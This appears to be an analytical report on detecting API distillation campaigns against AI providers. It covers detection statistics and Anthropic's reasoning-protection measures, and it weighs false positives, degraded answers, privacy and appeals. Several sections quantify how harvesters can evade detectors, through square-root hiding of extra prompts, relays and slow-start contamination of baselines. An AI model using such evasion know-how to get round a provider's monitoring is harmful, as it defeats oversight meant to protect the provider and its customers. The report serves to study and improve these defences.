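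If the campaign differs even slightly from organic traffic, the evidence builds up from week to week. An ideal test then needs on average about

ln(1/α) / D

weeks, where D measures how far the weekly scores with a campaign differ from those without one. With α at 1% and D at 0.5, that is about nine weeks. A disguise that halves D doubles the wait to about 18 weeks, so partial imitation delays detection without preventing it.

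A harvester can try to stay below this limit by adding only a few useful prompts to otherwise natural traffic. If ordinary users devote a share p of their prompts to the skill the harvester wants, the number of extra useful prompts that can stay hidden among n requests is about

m = √(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α)).

In WildChat, 1.48% of prompts fell in the maths region, so 19,680 ordinary requests (n for twelve weeks at 1,640 a week) would contain about 291 maths prompts. With α at 1%, the formula gives 51 extra maths prompts that can be hidden among that many requests. Researchers in covert communication call this relationship a square-root law, because sending four times as many requests hides only twice as many extra prompts.

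Together that makes about 342 maths prompts in twelve weeks. This could be plenty for a student in the elicitation regime, since 100 were enough for Qwen2.5-0.5B. SmolLM2 needed 1,000 to gain 7.5 points, so it would learn much less from 342.

The limit of 51 assumes an ideal test that knows which accounts to watch and which subject matters. Khilar's "least detectable" campaign was far above it, with maths in half its prompts. The information that each prompt gives such a test is

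d = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)),

where c is the campaign's share of useful prompts. With c at 0.5 and p at 0.0148, d is about 1.4, so the ideal test would need only three or four prompts on average. The real detectors missed the campaign in nearly every week because they had to find the accounts first.

A result from cryptography suggests that some harvesting could stay hidden even from a provider that knows which accounts to watch. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) considers defences that examine only the distribution of a client's queries. It proves that, for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no efficient defence of this kind can both let honest clients use the model freely and stop every extraction attack. The proof assumes that a standard problem, finding a hidden rule from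 slightly noisy data, is computationally very hard. Distinguishing the attacks' queries from innocent ones would take an impractical amount of computation. Language models are not small decision trees, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it rules out a general guarantee that watching queries is enough.

### Why relays are the hard case

Khilar's covert campaigns ran short of prompts that were both useful and natural. A relay doesn't have this problem, because its customers keep writing new ones. Anthropic attributed about 12 million requests to DeepSeek over 14 days. A relay that forwarded that many would collect nearly 180,000 real maths questions without changing anything, if maths questions made up 1.48% of its requests, as they do in WildChat.

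The α/π bound is also tightest here. If a relay's accounts send exactly what ordinary users send, an innocent group like them is present almost every week, so π is close to 1 and the detection rate can't be much higher than the false-alarm rate.

Real relays may not match ordinary users that closely. A relay mixes several people's requests in one account. It may also forward only the most valuable requests, as DeepSeek allegedly did with coding, and so send an unusual mix of subjects. Its customers may also differ from the provider's own. A detector could measure any of these differences.

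Nobody has tested this on prompts. In the closest experiment, Khilar's, a campaign of random prompts from real users went undetected, but its accounts didn't carry whole conversations as a relay's would. Khilar's timing study included relays, but only the times of their requests. Khilar calls a relay simulation the most important remaining experiment.

The cost to the harvester is unknown for the same reason. A relay operator needs a product with many users, and those users decide what to ask. But if the operator already wants the teacher's answers for its customers, as Moonshot allegedly did, saving those answers as training data costs almost nothing extra.

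### Shifting the baseline

Every detector described so far learns what is normal from past traffic. If some of that traffic came from a harvester, the detector may treat the harvester's campaign as normal too. Liu and colleagues measured this effect by adding attack prompts to MMD's reference pool, which should contain only organic prompts.

| Attack prompts in the reference pool | Organic windows flagged | Windows with 5% attack prompts flagged | Windows with 10% attack prompts flagged |
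|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 59.7% | 90.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 31.0% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 62.7% | 0.3% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 93.9% | 62.6% | 0.0% |

The pattern follows from the formula for MMD. If attack prompts make up a share ρ of the window and a share c of the pool, the expected score is proportional to (ρ − c)², so it depends only on the size of the difference between the two shares. In four cells of the table that difference is five percentage points, and the detector flagged 57–63% of the windows in each. It hardly ever flagged a window with the same share as the pool.

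A provider with a contaminated pool might therefore see very few alarms during the campaign and many when it stopped. But harvesting has to make up several percent of the reference traffic to do this much damage, which would take an enormous campaign at a large provider.

Khilar's group detectors are vulnerable to much smaller amounts of contamination, because their thresholds depend on the most unusual past weeks. Khilar simulated a campaign that grew steadily over eight weeks and compared it with one that started at full size. On the later, unseen weeks, the slow start cut the hollowed detector's detection rate from 98% to 32%. It cut the rate from 89% to 0% for the detector that examines up to 20 groups, and from 80% to 2% for the version of the two-scale test that uses all earlier weeks.

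A longer history doesn't help much. If the threshold is the score that only 1% of past windows exceeded, it rises to the campaign's level once contaminated windows make up more than 1% of the history. Even in a history of a hundred weeks (nearly two years), one contaminated week makes up 1%.

Growing gradually mostly delays the harvester. A campaign that grows steadily from almost nothing to full size over eight weeks sends about half as many requests in that time as one that starts at full size, so it loses about four weeks' worth of data. That loss matters little to an operator who plans to continue for a year, but it matters a lot to one who wants to copy a new model before its successor appears.

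*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves that when a test sets its threshold from reference examples, contamination in those examples normally makes the test too cautious. The test then raises fewer false alarms but also misses more real outliers, which fits Khilar's results. MMD can behave differently, as the table shows, because contamination also changes the traffic it compares each window with.

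To clean contaminated reference data, Bashari and colleagues recommend having people check a limited number of the highest-scoring examples, such as 50, and delete only the confirmed outliers. They warn against deleting the most suspicious examples automatically, because this also removes unusual but legitimate ones and can push the false-alarm rate above its target. A provider could have people check its highest-scoring past weeks in the same way. But the guarantees assume that nobody designed the contamination to defeat the test, and an investigator may not be able to recognise a harvester in old logs.

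Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of early reference traffic and thresholds alongside the regularly updated ones. In the development weeks, a frozen reference raised the two-scale test's detection rate for the slow-growing campaign from 12% to 44%, still far below the 95% for a sudden campaign. It also triggered false alarms 5.2% of the time, against a target of 1%, because ordinary traffic had changed too.

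Providers can also audit how their thresholds drift. Khilar tried to automate this with a test for a growing gap between scores against the frozen reference and scores against the recent one, but it detected only 3% of the slow-growing campaigns. A person could check whether a known event explains a rising threshold, which the automatic test couldn't do, but nobody has measured how well this manual check works.

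Another recommendation is to add up evidence over many weeks. This should help against padding and partial imitation, where each week differs slightly from normal. It is less promising against a slow start, because each week is still compared with the contaminated past.

The provider can slow down a suspicious group of accounts in randomly chosen weeks and check whether their work moves to other accounts. This test takes its standard of comparison from the random schedule instead of past traffic, so a harvester can't shift it in advance. In Khilar's simulations, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the group, but it also flagged most legitimate teams that did the same.

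## Whom do the tests wrongly flag, and what happens when a provider acts on them?

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are harvesting, and a test that flags 90% of the harvesters, or 900 accounts. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test also flags 999 of the 999,000 organic accounts, so slightly under half of its flags are correct. With a rate of 1%, it flags 9,990 organic accounts, and only about 8% of its flags are correct. At the 1% rate, a provider that banned every flagged account would ban about 11 organic accounts for each harvester.

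In general, the share of flags that are right is

hd / (hd + (1 − h)f),

where h is the share of accounts that harvest, d is the detection rate and f is the false-positive rate. When harvesters are this rare, f matters far more than d. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would only lift the 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would lift it to 90%.

A second check can do almost as much if it makes different mistakes. Suppose investigators compare all 10,890 flagged accounts with payment records, and this check also catches 90% of harvesters and wrongly flags 1% of other accounts. About 810 harvesters and 100 organic accounts would remain, so 89% of the flags would be right. A second test of the prompts would help much less, because a customer who resembles a harvester on one prompt test probably does on another.

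### Rates per week, per window and per account

The formula needs a false-positive rate per account, and most of the published rates count something else.

| Test | Published false-alarm rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| SEAT, on image queries | Under 0.05% | Accounts |
| MMD, on its original benchmark | 0.3% | Windows of 1,500 requests |
| Two-scale test, on the development weeks | 0.7% | Weeks of traffic from a whole population |
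| Timing classifier, on production traffic | Up to 4% | Random groups of accounts |

A 0.7% weekly rate means about one false alarm every 143 weeks, and each alarm flags a group of accounts. If a false alarm flags ten accounts out of a few hundred, the test wrongly flags several percent of customers that week and none in most other weeks. Putting 0.7% into the formula as f would therefore give a meaningless answer.

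Khilar converts the false-alarm rate into a number of accounts for the detector that examines up to 20 groups. If the rate from weeks with a few hundred accounts carried over to a population of 100,000, the detector would flag about 160 organic accounts a week, or 0.16% of accounts. Reviewing each one for 20 minutes would take 53 hours a week. The detector would raise about 8,300 flags a year, but probably on fewer customers than that, since a customer's work that looks unusual one month is likely to look unusual the next.

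Rates per window have a different problem because busy customers are tested more often. An account that sends 1,500 requests a day fills 365 windows a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.3% per window, and with independent errors, it has a 67% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, compared with 0.3% for an account that takes all year to send 1,500 requests. If a provider acted on single windows, its false alarms would therefore mostly affect its largest customers.

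### The customers who look like harvesters

Some kinds of work also set off more false alarms than others. The clearest measurements are for model evaluation. Khilar simulated harmless groups working through the test questions of GSM8K, a school maths benchmark, from 3 or 10 accounts. These groups set off the two-scale alarm in 79–80% of the development weeks, about as often as the maths distillation campaign did.

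Groups working through MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from dozens of subjects, triggered the test in only 2–7% of weeks, probably because its questions cover so many topics that the group's prompts don't lean far in any one direction. So a company testing a maths tutor is much more likely to be wrongly flagged than one testing a general assistant, even if both send the same number of requests in the same way.

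Khilar tried to filter out such groups and failed. One attempt ran a classifier that separates dataset questions from ordinary chat on the accounts the detector had picked. It caught no campaigns at a 1% false-alarm rate, because the most dataset-like accounts in every week belonged to ordinary users. Another filter, based on how predictable each account's sequence of topics was, left only 13% of the colluding accounts flagged, along with every one of the harmless evaluation accounts.

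Batch labelling uses a fixed instruction with a changing slot, as a harvesting script does. A company that labels five years of old complaints in one weekend is probably more likely to cause a false alarm than a retailer that labels complaints every night, because the retailer's prompts become part of the past traffic from which a detector learns its threshold.

Academic research can look even more like harvesting. Someone studying bias in hiring advice might send 20,000 copies of one prompt, changing only the applicant's name and degree. Researchers may also face more checks before they send anything. AI News reports in *Anthropic Claude faces industrial scale AI model distillation* that Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security-research programmes and start-ups.

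A provider can also make a mistake when the detector is right. If a school-software company has Anthropic's express approval to train a model on Claude's answers, its requests are distillation traffic, and the detector should flag them. The provider is wrong to treat that flag as a breach of contract. A register of approved projects could prevent this mistake, which better measurements of prompts can't. However, the register would give attackers a reason to steal approved accounts.

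The customers of a relay are harder to protect. A test may correctly flag the relay's account because its operator is distilling, even though most of the people whose requests pass through it are not. When Anthropic bans accounts in a proxy network that mixes distillation traffic with unrelated requests, the customers who sent the unrelated requests also lose access. Some of them had no right to it, since Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China. But the Kimi users whose requests Moonshot allegedly forwarded could not have known that Claude was answering them.

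### Slowing a suspected group at random

The randomised test that Khilar proposes, which slows a suspected group and checks whether its work moves to other accounts, has four steps:

1. The provider chooses the suspected group and a separate set of accounts to watch, and doesn't change either afterwards.
2. It tosses a coin for each of 12 weeks to decide whether to slow the group in that week. Requiring at least one slow week and one normal week leaves 4,094 possible schedules.
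3. It measures how many more prompts on the suspected subject the watched accounts send in the slow weeks than in the normal ones. Khilar also makes the comparison with a delay of one week, in case the work moves late, and keeps the larger difference.
4. It repeats the calculation for all 4,094 schedules with the same traffic. The p-value is the share of schedules that give a difference at least as large as the one for the real schedule.

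Suppose the watched accounts send 150 more maths prompts in the slow weeks, and 20 of the 4,094 schedules would give a difference of 150 or more. The p-value is then about 0.5%. It remains valid however much ordinary traffic drifts, because the provider's coin tosses are independent of exam seasons and product launches.

Khilar simulated the test with WildChat traffic, hiding a 50-account maths campaign among up to 10,000 accounts. In 120 runs where slowing the suspected group had no effect on the watched accounts, the test gave one false alarm at the 1% level, about as many as expected. When the suspected group contained about half of the campaign's accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved its work to the other half in the same week or the next. Campaigns that left the work undone escaped detection but lost 40% of their throughput, which a provider might accept. In the populations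 of 10,000, the suspected group contained all 50 of the campaign's accounts, so the campaign had no other accounts to move its work to.

Well-built business software also sends work through another key when one slows down, so that customers don't notice. Khilar simulated a legitimate team of 20 accounts that worked this way, with half of them in the suspected group. The team triggered the test in 82–98% of runs. The test is very good at detecting that work has moved, but this is little evidence of the work's purpose.

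The test also harms legitimate customers while it runs. At the precision that Khilar measured in populations of 5,000 to 7,500 accounts, it would slow about 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each detection. If a fair coin toss determined when to slow them, each would have slow service for about six of the 12 weeks. Most providers probably wouldn't accept that for paying business customers, though they might tolerate a much milder slowdown if it still moved the work.

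The test can also miss a campaign that switches to another company's model when its accounts slow down. The first provider then sees the work stop, as it would if the operator had given up.

In a toy simulation, Khilar also tried a harmless form of randomisation, ending each answer with one of four equivalent follow-up suggestions chosen at random. The test looked for accounts that acted on suggestions shown to other accounts. Within four weeks it detected 62% of campaigns that followed a tenth of the suggestions, but none that worked from a fixed list of prompts. It was exactly as likely to flag a legitimate team that shared its answers as it was to flag a campaign.

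### What Anthropic reported in October 2026

Anthropic, citing early evidence, reported on 12 October 2026 that harvested data had fallen by 90–99%, measured by the number of reasoning tokens extracted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

*Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them less than two hours after they began an attack. Anthropic concentrated on reasoning because that is what distillers most want. In its own test, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, while one trained on summaries of it scored 71.8%.

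Several of the measures don't try to identify harvesters. When a developer's software holds a long conversation with Claude, the API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and the software sends it back with the next request. Harvesters had been altering the earlier conversation to extract the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API now checks whether the instructions, tools and messages before the reasoning are unchanged. If they have changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this, drops the reasoning.

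| Measure | What it examines | Does it need to recognise harvesting? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved thinking | Whether the earlier conversation has changed | No |
| Limits on reusing reasoning | Which model and account are trying to read it | No |
| Two-stage classifier | Whether a request tries to extract reasoning | Yes, in the request |
| Tighter limits and charges | Repeated or blocked attempts | Yes, through the classifier |
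| Account bans | Evidence linking an account to distillation | Yes, in the account |

Prompt fingerprints could contribute to the last three measures but not to the first two. Anthropic's figure covers its new methods together, so the fall of 90–99% can't be credited to fingerprints, and most of it may come from closing off the reasoning. The figure also excludes ordinary answers, so a harvester who now collects only final answers, or summaries of the reasoning, would count as a success while still obtaining useful training data. Anthropic can presumably count only the harvesting it recognises, so unnoticed campaigns wouldn't appear in either the old total or the new one.

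### Who pays for these measures

According to 许, the classifier's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. Its two stages help keep the rate low. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the same design in the company's filters for dangerous requests. The first stage uses little compute and screens every exchange, passing only suspicious ones to a second stage that is more accurate but uses more compute. The first stage can tolerate many false positives because it doesn't refuse anything. If it passed on 5% of organic requests and the second stage wrongly blocked one in a hundred of those, customers would lose only 0.05% of their requests.

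If the 0.1% is a rate per request, as is usual for a filter like this, a customer who sends a million requests a month could have up to 1,000 of them wrongly blocked. A few customers could also fare much worse than the average. If all customers sent the same number of requests, and one in 1,000 had half of its requests wrongly blocked while the rest had none blocked, the overall rate would be only 0.05%. A company that studies how models reason could plausibly be one of the customers affected, and repeated blocks could also lead the provider to tighten the company's usage limits.

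Such a customer may also have to pay for requests blocked by mistake. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for requests that its safeguards block, if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1%. The charge makes repeated extraction attempts more expensive, but it removes one of the provider's reasons to avoid wrong blocks. The provider has a larger financial reason not to block, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic.

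Preserved thinking applies the same rule to every request it covers, so it has no false-positive rate in the usual sense. But it also interrupts developers who edit conversations for reasons Anthropic acknowledges are legitimate, such as summarising old messages to save space or changing the available tools partway through a task. These developers can keep their software running by dropping the reasoning, but that can use significantly more output tokens.

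One of these uses is protecting privacy. In its developer documentation, also called *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic tells developers who remove personal data or secrets from a conversation to also remove all the reasoning after the point where that information first appears. Claude then has to continue without that reasoning, so a developer who deletes a customer's address at the customer's request may get worse or more expensive answers for the rest of that conversation.

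Anthropic first applied the rule to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, where it saw the most distillation-related abuse. On most of the affected models, a new start-up therefore has to adapt its software while an older competitor doesn't. On the newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the rule applies to everyone.

The limits on moving reasoning between accounts disrupt legitimate teams less than the throttling test does. Accounts within the same organisation on Anthropic's platform, Amazon's cloud or Google's are linked automatically, so a company that spreads its work over several of them can still move reasoning between them.

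### The US agencies' recommendations

In their September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three immediate actions to American AI companies, the first of which is to look for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They specifically mention accounts that use far more than their subscription would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at their maximum, and throughput on the scale of a large enterprise.

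These signs are easy to measure without reading any prompts. They also appear when a start-up launches or when a company has just moved its product over from another provider. They seem reasonable grounds for a closer look, especially together with a rare shared template, but too weak to justify a ban.

The second recommendation is more troubling. The agencies want companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the harvested data less valuable. If the suspicion is right, this has an advantage over a ban, because the harvester may keep paying for poor training data instead of opening a new account. But at the 1% false-positive rate in the opening example, 11 honest customers would get altered answers for every harvester who did.

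Customers who are wrongly flagged might never find out that a provider is deliberately giving them worse answers. A blocked request produces an error that a developer can investigate, but a subtly worse answer looks like an ordinary mistake by the model. The harm could be serious if the customer used the answer in medical or legal work. Worse answers would also make evaluations inaccurate, and evaluation teams are among the customers that prompt tests are most likely to flag. A team might publish a benchmark score without knowing that the provider had weakened the model.

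Harvesters may be better placed than wrongly flagged customers to notice altered answers. The same agencies report that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to detect defensive countermeasures. A harvester could compare answers across many accounts and discard the altered ones, which a small firm with one account can't do. According to AI News, Anthropic says it aims to develop countermeasures that don't degrade the service for paying customers, but that is difficult to guarantee when the provider can't be sure which customers are harvesting.

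The third recommendation is that model providers, cloud platforms and companies that route requests compare what they see. This addresses a weakness, since a campaign split among four companies gives each only part of the evidence. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the White House had similar plans in April 2026 to share information about foreign distillation attempts with American companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices with them.

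Sharing lists of flagged customers also makes mistakes more harmful. A start-up wrongly banned by one provider can usually move to another, but if several providers act on the same list, it may lose access to every leading model at once. Each new refusal may also look like independent confirmation of the first. A shared list would be safer if each entry included the type of evidence and an expiry date, and if every recipient had to check its own records before acting.

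The companies in this exchange compete with one another. A provider that investigates distillation can learn what its rivals are working on, and it has a commercial interest in defining misuse broadly. Sharing technical indicators, such as a code computed from a rare template, raises fewer concerns than sharing customers' names, prompts or volumes. Even then, someone other than the providers may need to check that the list of indicators doesn't block legitimate competitors.

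How much of this harm to accept depends on how much distillation matters. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they lock in new restrictions. Anthropic's test partly answers that question, since access to the full reasoning added 8.6 points over access to summaries. A measure that protects the reasoning without singling out customers is easier to justify than one that degrades answers on weak suspicion.

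### Privacy and appeals

To find coordinated accounts, a provider has to analyse everyone's prompts together, including those of customers who have done nothing unusual, and keep some record of past traffic. Khilar advises preserving early reference data to protect against slow-growing campaigns, but this conflicts with deleting customers' data promptly. Keeping embeddings instead of text reduces customers' exposure but doesn't eliminate it, because embeddings still contain the information about a prompt's meaning that makes them useful.

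Khilar warns that pooling users' prompts into one statistic can also open side channels, which let outsiders learn private information indirectly. For example, someone with a few test accounts might infer what other customers have been asking about by seeing which of those accounts get flagged. Khilar recommends that providers act only after human review. That protects customers from automatic bans, but employees will read some innocent people's prompts, so a provider should limit who can see them and for how long.

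Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for all reasons between July and December 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). If 1% of those bans were mistakes, 14,500 account holders would need a way to get them reversed.

An appeal against a distillation flag is unusually hard to decide. An honest customer needs a detailed explanation of the flag to respond to it, but the same details would show a real harvester what to change. The customer also can't prove from the prompts alone that nobody trained a model on the answers. A reviewer could ask for other evidence, such as the name of the benchmark, the product that uses the answers, a contract that permits training, or proof that the linked accounts belong to one company. A harvester could invent some of this, but faking it consistently across thousands of accounts would be harder.

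A ban within two hours limits what a harvester can collect, but it can also take an honest company's product offline before anyone there has read the notice. If a provider has no strong evidence beyond the prompts, it could temporarily limit the account's volume while a person reviews the case. This would still restrict how much a harvester could collect, but an honest customer's product could keep running at a reduced level.

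Successful appeals would also help a provider estimate its false-positive rate, but would miss many errors. Relay customers can't appeal for an account they don't own, people whose answers have become worse without notice don't know there is anything to appeal, and some small customers will move to another provider instead of appealing. Reviewing a random sample of flagged accounts would give a better estimate.
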